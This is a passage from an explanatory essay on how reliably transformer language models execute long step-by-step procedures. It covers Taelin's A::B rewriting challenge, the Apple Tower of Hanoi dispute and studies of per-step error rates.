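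Yang and colleagues also prove that a fixed transformer with this erasing rule can simulate any Turing machine, using a number of tokens proportional to the machine's steps and a window proportional to the tape it uses. The transformer records the machine's steps one token at a time. When the text reaches about twice the length of a copy of the current tape, the transformer replaces the record with that copy, since copying after every step would be far slower. For a machine that runs for a million steps on 1,000 squares of tape, the transformer would make about a thousand copies of a thousand tokens each. This roughly doubles the number of tokens, but the window never needs to hold more than about 3,000 of them.

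The theorem is consistent with Cui and colleagues' result that summarising leaves a system with only the power of a finite-state machine, because Yang and colleagues let the window grow with the tape and Cui and colleagues do not. With a fixed window, erasing lets a run continue indefinitely, but the window still limits how much information the model can hold at once.

For many procedures, only the first limit matters. Brösamle and Eckstein's Sudoku solver completed its longest searches by continuing from its own summaries. Summarising also helps in their theoretical construction, where it lets the model's size grow with the logarithm of the memory used instead of the logarithm of the running time. But the summary has to contain the exact state of the procedure. A coding assistant's prose summary can leave out a digit that a later step needs, and a system without other storage cannot recover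 it.

Adding outside storage would remove the second limit as well. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) combines PENCIL's erasing rule with an external memory, so the model can clear its intermediate work from the window and still look up what it has stored. If that memory can grow, the system meets Cui and colleagues' condition for universality without a larger window.

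## The A::B challenge: a $10,000 bet on a simple rewriting task

A finite context window hardly matters for a procedure that ends within a few dozen steps. In April 2024 the programmer Victor Taelin posted such a procedure on Twitter as "a simple puzzle GPTs will NEVER solve", using "GPTs" to mean transformer language models in general. He wrote in the post, reproduced on the prediction-market page *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently*, that most children could learn the puzzle and solve it in a minute. He took the failure of every existing model as proof that these models cannot reason about anything outside their training data and will never develop new science.

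### The four rules

The puzzle uses four symbols: A#, #A, B# and #B. (Taelin calls them tokens, but a language model's tokeniser may well split A# in two.) Whenever two neighbours have their # signs facing each other, the solver must rewrite the pair. Taelin, in *GPTs dumb*, gives one rule for each case:

| Pair | Becomes |
|---|---|
| A# #A | Nothing |
| A# #B | #B A# |
| B# #A | #A B# |
| B# #B | Nothing |

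Facing symbols with the same letter cancel, and facing symbols with different letters swap places. Taelin's own example goes like this:

```
B# A# #B #A B#     swap A# #B
B# #B A# #A B#     remove B# #B
A# #A B#           remove A# #A
B#
```

A# and B# effectively move right, while #A and #B move left. In each step, a right-mover meets a left-mover. A string of 12 symbols therefore takes longest when six right-movers come before six left-movers and nothing cancels, which makes 6 × 6 = 36 steps. Only two of the 16.8 million possible strings take that long: six A# followed by six #B, and six B# followed by six #A. Taelin puts the average at six steps in *A::B Prompting Challenge*.

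### The terms of the bet

The first post showed a string of seven symbols, and it turned out that models could solve strings of that length. Taelin admitted that the original statement was "absolutely wrong", explained that the string had only been an example, and offered $10,000 for a prompt that could solve random strings of 12. There are only 16,384 strings of seven symbols, so a long enough prompt could list all the answers. No prompt could list the answers for 12 symbols, especially within the 8,000 tokens that Taelin allowed.

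Within that limit, entrants could put anything in the prompt, such as worked examples, code or academic papers. The model then received one string and had to answer in a single inference call, with up to 32,000 tokens for its working and its answer. Taelin banned fine-tuning, internet access and code interpreters, and accepted only public transformer models released before the contest. A winning prompt had to solve 45 of 50 strings, each needing 0 to 24 steps. Entrants first posted a cryptographic hash of their prompt, which committed them to its wording without showing it to rivals.

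The A::B challenge is an unusually clean test of token-only execution, because the model answers in a single call, without a context manager like the one in the Lag-system simulation.

The ban on tools was necessary. One participant offered a ChatGPT solution to one of the harder strings, and another noticed that ChatGPT's code interpreter had run code. The first participant had not known that the rules forbade this.

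### The argument about architecture

Taelin expected AI to solve such problems eventually, but he argued that transformers, a design from 2017, have limitations that make the puzzle intractable "no matter how much you scale them". He believed that learning new concepts and proving hard theorems require long reasoning, which a GPT can't sustain if it can't perform long symbolic manipulations. He thought connecting the model to a service such as Wolfram Alpha would not help, because such a service only collects solutions that people have already designed.

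Some people replied that humans make mistakes too. Taelin answered that a model may also review its work and fix its errors, and that the human calculators of the Mathematical Tables Project multiplied 20-digit numbers correctly more than 99% of the time.

Merrill and Sabharwal's 2023 proof had already made this claim doubtful as a statement about the architecture, since the contest let models write at length. It was still an open question whether any model trained on ordinary text could reliably apply four unfamiliar rules.

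The puzzle is also a poorer test of long manipulation than it looks, because it has a shortcut. Symbols with different letters only pass through each other, so the As never affect the Bs. A solver can treat A# as an opening bracket and #A as its closing bracket, treat B# and #B as a second kind of bracket, and delete every matched pair, ignoring any brackets of the other kind in between. The answer is whatever remains, with the left-movers written first and each group in its original order. In the example above, the first B# matches #B, A# matches #A, and the last B# is left over.

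Finding the matches takes only counting and comparing, which constant-depth circuits with MAJORITY gates can do. The known limit on a single forward pass therefore does not rule out a model solving the puzzle without writing any steps. A correct answer therefore does not prove that the model performed the rewrites, just as GPT-3.5's sorted lists did not prove that it had executed the sorting algorithm.

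### How people beat it

Success rates started at about 10% with the best models of the time and passed 90% within 48 hours, according to the newsletter item *Anime pfp anon eclipses $10k A::B prompting challenge*. Taelin announced that "the challenge has been beaten" and credited the winning prompt to Bob, who posts as @futuristfrog. Commenters under *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently* said the solution used Claude 3 Opus, and one called the solution "comically long and verbose" for such a problem.

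Some people changed the symbols. A# and #A contain the same two characters in a different order, and one market commenter suspected that the tokeniser was part of the trouble. The commenter replaced the symbols with A, B, C and D and added a few instructions. GPT-4 then made a single mistake, in the second step, which left an extra D in the result. This was only one trial, but it fits Rahmani's later finding that tokenisation causes errors when models trace operations on strings. At least one contest entry, by a participant called ismellpillows, apparently also replaced the symbols, and it solved 11 of 12 strings with an early version of GPT-4.

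Another technique was to fix the layout of every step. A commenter called mateon1, who discovered the contest too late to enter, wrote a prompt in which the model plays a computer terminal running a Python program. No interpreter runs the program, so the model has to produce its output. In this format, Taelin's example would look like this:

```
B# A# #B #A B#
B# ( A# #B ) #A B#  ->  "#B A#"
B# #B A# #A B#
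( B# #B ) A# #A B#  ->  ""
A# #A B#
( A# #A ) B#  ->  ""
B#
```

The model chooses a pair and applies a rule on one line, then writes the new string on the next, so each line requires at most a small decision. The Mixtral models still failed, repeatedly rewriting pairs such as A# A#, to which no rule applies. According to mateon1, the prompt took ten minutes to write, and stronger models might have succeeded with it.

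### The cost prize

A second prize of $2,500 went to the cheapest prompt that worked, and it had a lower pass mark.

| | Main prize | Cost prize |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | 45 of 50 (90%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Chance of passing with a prompt that solves 80% of strings | About 5% | About 56% |

The last row assumes that all strings are equally hard. Even so, a pass in the cost contest is much weaker evidence of reliability and should not count as a 90% success rate.

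Taelin awarded this prize to choltha, whose prompt was essentially the work of another participant, aniemerg. Claude 3 Opus read 108,128 tokens and wrote 15,211 to solve the test's 12 strings, at a cost of $2.76, or 23 cents per string. On average it wrote fewer than 1,300 tokens per string, out of the 32,000 allowed. More than half of the money went on rereading the long prompt for every string. A GPT-4 entry from ismellpillows cost only $1.85, but ismellpillows published the test results after the deadline, and choltha argued that this was too late.

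Other attempts failed for different reasons. Claude 3 Sonnet, a smaller model than Opus, made too many mistakes for choltha to get it to solve 10 of the 12 strings. Another participant's prompt solved eight. Of its four failures, three hit the model's limit of 4,096 output tokens and one was a wrong answer.

### Strings of 20 symbols

Before anyone had won, Taelin wrote that a winning prompt would not mean GPTs could solve the problem in general. He predicted that no GPT would ever handle 20-symbol strings without a code interpreter. A string of that length can take up to 100 steps (10 × 10), but only two of the roughly one trillion possible strings take that many, and most take far fewer.

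He was right that success at 12 does not guarantee success at 20. If a model solves 90% of strings that take six steps, and its errors are independent, its accuracy per step is about 98.3%, and it would get through 100 steps only 17% of the time. This is a reason to expect more errors from a particular model, but it does not support the word "ever", since a later model may have a higher accuracy per step.

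There is little direct evidence on longer strings. SpellcraftAI's Turing-machine prompt for Claude 3 Opus reached 100% on 24-step solutions, which are as long as the hardest runs in the contest but far short of 100 steps. Traders in the prediction market put the chance that GPT-5 could consistently solve strings of at least 20 symbols from Taelin's original wording, without tools, at 79%, but this is only a forecast.

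*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of more than 100 puzzle generators with automatic marking. One of them, named "ab", appears to be Taelin's puzzle, with a length of 10 in the easy setting and 25 in the hard one. Across the algorithmic puzzles as a group, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 25.6 percentage points lower in the hard setting than in the easy one, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 27.9 points lower. Those puzzles range from sorting numbers to rotating matrices, so the averages are weak evidence about Taelin's puzzle in particular. They do show that reasoning models of early 2025 still did much worse on larger instances.

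Newer models have done harder tasks, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's long program runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs with swapped meanings. A full written reduction of a 20-symbol string should fit into several thousand tokens, well within a current model's output limit, so the best of them can very likely do it. Taelin's larger prediction, that GPTs would never develop new science, now looks wrong, because an OpenAI model solved the famous open problem in May 2026.

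### Who supplied the algorithm

Many people were unimpressed by the winning prompts because a human had written them. One commenter under *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently* objected that the solutions relied on an engineered prompt, "which is very different from just the problem statement", and expected the bare statement to be much harder. The usual reply is that every processor is given its program, and we still say a laptop sorted a list even though a programmer wrote the sorting routine.

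The reply works against Taelin's claim about the architecture, because he said a transformer could not carry out the manipulation at all, and his terms let entrants put code and worked examples in the prompt. It does not work against his claims about reasoning and science, which depend partly on finding a method. Following a method someone else has written out doesn't show that a model can find one.

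Both sides, however, overstate how much of the algorithm the entrants supplied. Taelin's four rules already give a complete procedure: find a facing pair, rewrite it, and repeat until there are none. The solver can rewrite the pairs in any order, and the same symbols will cancel. A prompt like mateon1's adds a layout and worked examples, which help the model keep its place and copy the rest of the string correctly.

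A conventional chip needs no such help once it has a valid program. If the early 10% and the later 90% refer to comparable strings, the difference mostly reflects how hard Opus was to program. Opus could execute the procedure, but stating the rules plainly was not enough to make it do so reliably. The entrants had also worked on their prompts for this puzzle alone, and getting Opus to run a different rewriting system might have required repeating that work. The contest is therefore much stronger evidence that the model is a processor for one small program than that it is a general-purpose one.

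## The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. The procedures were much longer than the A::B puzzle, some running to hundreds of steps, and accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Most of the public argument that followed was about whether language models reason. The more important result for execution is that putting the solution method in the prompt did not help.

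### The puzzle and its length

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of discs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A short recursive procedure does this:

```
to move n discs to the target peg:
  if n is more than 1, move the top n − 1 discs to the spare peg
  move disc n to the target peg
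  if n is more than 1, move the n − 1 discs onto disc n
```

This is the full run for three discs, where disc 1 is the smallest and each stack reads from bottom to top:

```
Move              Peg 0   Peg 1   Peg 2
start             3 2 1   -       -
disc 1 to peg 2   3 2     -       1
disc 2 to peg 1   3       2       1
disc 1 to peg 1   3       2 1     -
disc 3 to peg 2   -       2 1     3
disc 1 to peg 0   1       2       3
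disc 2 to peg 2   1       -       3 2
disc 1 to peg 2   -       -       3 2 1
```

Adding a disc means solving the previous puzzle twice, with one move in between. The shortest solutions for one to four discs therefore take 1, 3, 7 and 15 moves, and n discs take 2^n − 1. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the best-known reply to Apple, estimates that each move in Apple's format, such as [1, 0, 2], takes 10 tokens. The next table compares the resulting lengths with Apple's limit of 64,000 tokens.

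| Discs | Moves | Tokens to list them once | Share of 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

Apple also prompted models to include complete lists of moves in their thinking. A model that did so would write the list at least twice, and the list for 12 discs would no longer fit.

### What Apple found

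In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue pieces on a line swap sides using a single gap, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver restacks blocks into a given order.

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, V3. They also tested o3-mini and a smaller DeepSeek model. They analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size and used a simulator to check every move. A solution could use more moves than necessary, but one illegal move made it fail.

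On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on the largest. The reasoning models wrote more as puzzles grew, but began to write less near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, though they were mostly well below their token limits. This drop in length was largest in o3-mini.

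Claude with thinking was nearly perfect on five discs, which take 31 moves. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disc puzzles, but its accuracy collapsed at nine. The first wrong move usually came early, around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight discs and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten.

Claude sometimes got past move 100 with ten discs but failed before move 50 with twelve. The shortest twelve-disc solution begins with the complete ten-disc solution, while the two largest discs stay in place, so the model was failing on moves it could make in the smaller puzzle. A fixed error rate per move would not produce this pattern, though differences between attempts might account for some of it.

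### The algorithm in the prompt

In another experiment, Shojaee and colleagues added pseudocode for the recursive procedure to the prompt and told the model it could use this as a scratchpad. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at roughly the same number of discs, even though following a method should take much less work than finding one.

Critics suggested that the models had already memorised this famous algorithm, so the pseudocode added nothing. One of Apple's transcripts supports this. In it, Claude solved the two-disc puzzle, checked the same solution repeatedly, and then recited the standard recursive method. But if the models already knew the method, they probably failed originally because they couldn't carry it out, which is worse for the claim that they can execute procedures.

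Apple responded by repeating the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again, supplying the algorithm did not help. This result is weaker evidence about execution than the Hanoi result. The Hanoi pseudocode determines every move, while the Checker Jumping pseudocode tries the pieces one after another and backtracks from dead ends. With four pieces a side, the solution takes 24 moves, but a model that followed the pseudocode faithfully might have to write out a much longer search.

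Even there, the answer only has to be a list of moves. Unless the model writes out which discs are on each peg in its thinking, it has to infer each disc's position from the last move that mentioned it, much as the transformers in the universality proofs recover the tape from a record of changes. It also has to track which parts of the recursion are unfinished. Asking for the full arrangement after every move would have made the test closer to the execution traces described earlier.

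### Output limits and unfinished lists

Lawsen, who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, argued that Apple had mainly measured limits on output. The first version of his comment assumed that models rewrite the whole list after every move, which would limit them to six or seven discs. Readers pointed out that they don't, and the revised version puts the limit at 12 or 13. An eight-disc answer uses 4% of the token budget, so running out of tokens cannot explain the collapse at that size. Apple has since removed puzzles with more than 12 discs from its results. In another rerun, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) allowed 30,000 tokens, and no output was cut off.

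In his revised argument, Lawsen says models stop well before the limit because they avoid writing very long lists. The evidence includes an output posted on Twitter in which a model described the pattern and added, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". In a blog post, Sean Goedecke reports trying some of Apple's prompts on DeepSeek-R1 and likewise argues that models give up on long lists. *Lost in Context* (2026) studies this tendency further, using Hanoi prompts to look for signs of "context anxiety" in long tasks.

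Early stopping would explain why the models wrote less on larger puzzles, and a grader that counts every unfinished list as a failure does not distinguish a model that stopped early from one that could not solve the puzzle. But early stopping does not explain illegal moves. *BeyondBench* (2025) reports that Qwen3-4B, a small model, solved the seven-disc puzzle correctly up to move 22 and then put disc 5 on top of disc 3. Every odd-numbered move in the shortest solution moves disc 1, so the model failed to follow even this simple pattern at move 23. It continued with invalid moves and stated at move 63 that all the discs had reached the target, although the puzzle needs at least 127 moves.

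Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. Each new prompt started from the arrangement the model had reached. In ten trials at each size, the model still failed consistently from about eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four discs. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

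This is good evidence against a pure output limit, but the short requests add another difficulty. A model that starts in the middle of a solution has to work out the next move from the arrangement of the disks, without the earlier moves to show where it is in the recursion.

Another suggestion was that random token selection caused the errors. Apple reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, and its accuracy collapsed at eight discs instead of nine. Randomness was therefore not the main cause, and a model that always takes the top-scoring token can still be wrong.

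### River crossings with no solution

Lawsen's strongest criticism concerns River Crossing. Apple's larger puzzles used a three-person boat, which cannot get six or more pairs across, so the models scored zero on puzzles that have no solution. Apple accepted this and limited its analysis to five pairs or fewer, but replied that most models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves.

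When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable river-crossing puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat that held four. Its hardest case was five pairs with a boat that held three, where very few sequences of crossings work. A puzzle's size is therefore a poor measure of its difficulty.

The model that solved the river puzzle with 100 pairs failed at the eight-disc Tower of Hanoi, although the solutions are similar in length, at 197 trips and 255 moves. With a boat for four, the river puzzle can be solved by repeatedly sending two pairs across and having one pair bring the boat back, which never separates an actor from their agent. To execute this procedure, the model only has to keep track of which pair is next, while in the Tower of Hanoi it has to keep track of a constantly changing arrangement.

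### Asking for a program instead

Lawsen also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 to write a Lua function that prints the solution for 15 discs. They did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. Listing the moves would have taken about 328,000 tokens.

This is good evidence that the models understood how to solve the puzzle. But it tests whether a model can describe a procedure, and the dispute is about whether it can execute one. The function is only a few lines long, however many discs there are. If someone runs it, the Lua interpreter makes all 32,767 moves and keeps track of the pegs. In terms of the earlier comparison with a calculator, the model supplies the procedure and an ordinary processor performs the steps.

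The function is also essentially the algorithm that Apple had put in the prompt. Success at writing the algorithm in Lawsen's test is compatible with failure to carry it out in Apple's experiment, and together the two results suggest that the weakness was in execution.

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple replied that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so letting models use tools would reveal little about their reasoning. They compared it to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand. That is a fair reason for banning tools, but it does not make the ability to list moves a good measure of understanding, since someone can know the recursive method and still lose their place after 200 moves.

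Gary Marcus, a prominent AI critic, acknowledges in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM) that many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs, but he replies that this is why people invented computers. As an argument about reasoning, this holds models to a higher standard than people, but it is the right standard for something that is supposed to be a general-purpose processor.

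### Later models and better controls

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) points out a general problem with puzzle studies, that a larger puzzle has both a longer solution and more to keep track of. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, avoided this by always using ten discs and varying how many of the solution's first moves they asked for. They also numbered the discs in random order so that a memorised solution would not work.

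Raju and Netrapalli's prompt included a simpler algorithm than Apple's. To find which disc to move, the model writes the move number in binary and finds the position of the last 1, counting from the right. Move 12, for example, is 1100, so the third-smallest disc moves. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 still became inaccurate on long runs, which confirms Apple's finding that an explicit algorithm does not prevent failure. Raju and Netrapalli could fit the decline with a formula based on small errors building up in attention, and they concluded that it was not a collapse of reasoning.

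Newer models do better on some of the puzzles. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, without giving them a solution method. They graded the puzzles by level of difficulty:

| Puzzle | Result |
|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | All six models solved levels 1 and 2; only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still succeeded at level 4 |
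| Checker Jumping | Several models collapsed at level 2; GPT-5 Pro lasted longest |
| River Crossing | Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro stayed reliable throughout; the others often collapsed from level 2 |

No model was best on every puzzle, so success on one puzzle is a poor predictor of success on another. The study's "collapse" category also includes unfinished answers and answers in the wrong format, so it too leaves unclear whether a model was unable to solve a puzzle or declined to.

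Utsho and colleagues take a sudden drop in accuracy as a sign that models use rough heuristics, because they expect real algorithmic reasoning to decline gradually. But in the Tower of Hanoi, a constant error rate can also cause a sudden drop, because each added disc roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that made independent errors on one move in a thousand would solve 77% of eight-disc puzzles but only 2% of twelve-disc ones. The models in this study are older than GPT-5.6 Sol, which did well on many long program runs, so current models can probably solve longer puzzles.

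In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026), who both have ties to Apple, tried to find out which part of execution fails. They put the best strategy in the prompt and allowed no tools. In one set-up, they used a separate call for each step, where the model saw only the current position and had to write the next move and the resulting position. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 discs, o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any step, usually because it chose the wrong move. Software can often correct such scattered errors by asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. Other researchers used a similar scheme for a Hanoi run of a million steps.

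Voting worked less well in Checker Jumping, where the models got a few positions wrong more than half the time. With 13 pieces a side, o4-mini usually chose the right move but then left out a red piece when it copied a long row of them. GPT-5.2 sometimes added a blue one. The discs in the Tower of Hanoi all have different numbers, which makes such copying errors less likely. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but did not test this.

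They got past these positions with a different method. When the answers for a step disagreed, their software also requested the next eight steps from both the current position and the previous one, and kept sampling until one answer was three votes ahead. With this method, GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting solved the puzzle with 17 pieces a side, which takes 323 moves, in 80% of runs. The models Apple tested had collapsed at four pieces a side. But each solution took an average of 43.5 million tokens, or about 135,000 per move. The outside software also stored the position and discarded the wrong answers.

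## How long a model can keep executing without a mistake

A small, constant error rate could explain why models in the puzzle studies executed dozens of moves correctly and then went wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, its chance of completing *n* steps without a mistake is *p*^*n*. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake. To have an even chance of completing a million error-free steps, it must average fewer than one error per million steps.

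| Step accuracy | Chance of completing 1,000 steps | Length with an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |
| 99.9999% | 99.9% | 693,147 steps |

Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 debate, where one of his slides read "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same arithmetic. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% barely changes a model's score on short tasks, but it makes the runs the model can complete about ten times longer.

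Real errors are not independent, which can make runs either shorter or longer than the formula predicts. Suppose a model always gets one step of a 1,000-step procedure wrong and the rest right. Its average step accuracy is 99.9%, but it never completes the procedure without a mistake. If the model instead makes no errors in nine runs out of ten and gets 1% of the steps wrong in the tenth, its average accuracy is still 99.9%, but it completes 90% of its runs without a mistake. Errors may also become more frequent as the text gets longer, and a model may notice a mistake and fix it.

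### Executing a plan supplied in full

Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure execution without any planning. Their prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. The model then receives some of the words, and for each one it has to look up the number and add it to a running total. If "apple" is 40, "chair" is −15 and "river" is 22, the totals are 40, 25 and 47.

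The first experiment tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. The models received one word per turn and had to give the new total immediately. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first word, but larger models lasted more turns before making a mistake. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns.

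In another experiment, the models received all the words at once, and the researchers searched for the longest list on which each model got at least 80% of the totals right. Even models with hundreds of billions of parameters could not handle more than six words when they had to answer without writing any steps. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, handled more than 100. The last column of the next table converts the other results into error rates, assuming that errors are independent.

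| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words | 1 in 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 1 in 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 1 in 540 steps |

These models date from 2025, and the gap between GPT-5 and the rest suggests that such figures go out of date quickly. The figures may also overstate the models' ability, because numbers can be added in any order. A model can split the list into groups, add up each group and check the subtotals. Sinha and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they note that the task is in theory parallelisable. A run of 2,176 additions is therefore easier than 2,176 moves of the Tower of Hanoi, where each move depends on the one before.

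### Errors that lead to more errors

In the one-word-per-turn experiment, the models became less accurate as the run went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the number of wrong answers in the history increased. The researchers counted an answer as right if it followed correctly from the previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the decline was not just the result of earlier errors carrying over into later totals.

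Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They say it happens because a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a series of wrong totals is another wrong total. Very large models without reasoning training were almost perfect at turn 100 if the history was correct, but wrong answers in the history still made them less accurate.

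Reasoning training removed the effect. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards correct answers instead of likely continuations. Another is that the models work out each turn afresh, as suggested by the fact that their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. If so, they presumably added up all the words again at every turn, which takes more work than continuing from a stored total but avoids carrying earlier errors forward.

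Telling models that had no reasoning training to check their answers helped only partly. But a model that catches and repairs nine out of ten of its errors can complete runs ten times as long, provided that the checking doesn't introduce new ones. The tests with long lists graded only the final total, so the implied error rates in the table count only errors that the model left uncorrected.

### A formula for the decline

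Raju and Netrapalli found that *p*^*n* fits real results poorly. They gave three reasoning models a total of 200,000 prompts covering eight kinds of task, including reversing lists, adding, multiplying, and their Tower of Hanoi test with randomly numbered discs.

In this account, errors come from attention. Each step of such a task requires only a few tokens, such as two digits and a carry, but the model also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. Since the tokens come from a small set, such as the ten digits, the resulting errors tend to push in the same direction and build up in proportion to the length of the task. The model writes a wrong token once the accumulated error crosses a threshold.

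The resulting formula has two adjustable numbers. One, *r*, is a noise rate, and the other, *q*, is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. For a task of length *c*, the accuracy is γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2), where Γ is the gamma function and γ the incomplete gamma function. When *q* is 2, this simplifies to

> accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

The next table shows this curve for *r* = 0.0001, beside a constant error rate chosen to give the same accuracy at length 100.

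| Length | Constant, independent errors | Raju and Netrapalli's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |
| 400 | 16% | 6% |

With the formula, accuracy stays close to perfect for longer and then drops more steeply.

The formula fitted almost all the results well but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they made it follow one digit-by-digit method, the formula fitted again. The good fit is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for the explanation behind it, because they adjusted both of the formula's parameters separately for each model and task, and a version in which the errors do not reinforce one another fitted about as well. They rejected that version because it gave values of *q* that were harder to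 interpret.

Their account also suggested that labeling every digit with its place would reduce errors. A prompt told the model to turn the numbers into polynomials, so that 7,869 becomes 7*x*³ + 8*x*² + 6*x* + 9, multiply those, and convert the result back. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied long numbers more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

### A claimed limit of 19 to 31 steps

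In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) put the limit far lower than Sinha and colleagues did. They tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.5. In their main task, the model must turn one arrangement of 8, 12 or 16 items into another by swapping neighbours, and write out the arrangement after every swap. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. Accuracy fell below half at a depth of 19 to 31, depending on the model. On puzzles deeper than 20, the models scored 17 to 42% unaided and 76 to 94% with a tool.

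The tool was a search program that returned the whole solution, so the model just had to call it and copy the result. The higher scores therefore show only that an ordinary program solves this puzzle better than the model does.

The researchers estimate that GPT-4o's error rate starts at 2% per step and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step. At a constant 2%, it would have an even chance of completing about 34 steps without a mistake, but the rise cuts this to 22. Errors also clustered, as in Sinha's experiments. A step was wrong 3.1% of the time after a correct step and 8.9% of the time after an error.

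Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1. It handled more than 100 steps in Sinha's test but only 29 in Guo and colleagues' test, even though the required accuracy was 80% in Sinha's and only 50% in Guo's. Better models therefore cannot explain the whole difference, and much of it must come from the tasks. Sinha's models received every step of the plan, while Guo's had to find the swaps themselves. The prompt did not mention an easy method, which is to keep swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Each step was also much bigger in Guo's test, because the models had to copy out up to 16 items, or about 480 in 30 swaps, instead of updating a single number. The model had put an item in the wrong position in 35% of the failed runs that the researchers classified, and had declared success too early in another 21%.

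The search for the swaps may matter less than this suggests. GPT-4o's accuracy also fell below 50% at 21 steps when it simulated a finite-state machine and at 19 steps when it traced short Python programs, and in both tasks the input determines every step. However, Guo and colleagues published only prompts worded for the search task, so it is hard to tell what the models had to do in the others.

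Guo and colleagues attribute the decline to the transformer architecture, mainly because training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 correct solutions raised its accuracy on the deeper puzzles only from 18.4% to 19.3%. But they trained one small model on one fairly small set of examples, and they acknowledge that larger experiments are needed to distinguish a limit of the architecture from a lack of data.

Their theory does not establish a ceiling either. They calculate that a single attention layer can carry about 18,000 bits, while an arrangement of 16 items takes only 44, so they attribute the errors to attention becoming more spread out as a run gets longer. They measured this spread in open models, but it accounts for only about 11% of the rise in errors that their formula needs, and they did not measure what causes the rest.

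Other transformers have gone far beyond 31 steps. Brösamle and Eckstein's Sudoku solver stayed accurate over millions of tokens, and an interpreter compiled into a transformer's weights makes no errors. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) describes adding exact arithmetic circuits to the weights of existing models. In Qwen 3.5 4B, the circuit got all 1,200 test problems right, but the model gave seven wrong answers because the rest of the network kept writing after the circuit had finished. The limit of 19 to 31 steps therefore applies to certain trained models with certain prompts. Sinha and colleagues likewise describe their own results as observations about current models, not inherent properties of transformers.

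### A million moves without an error

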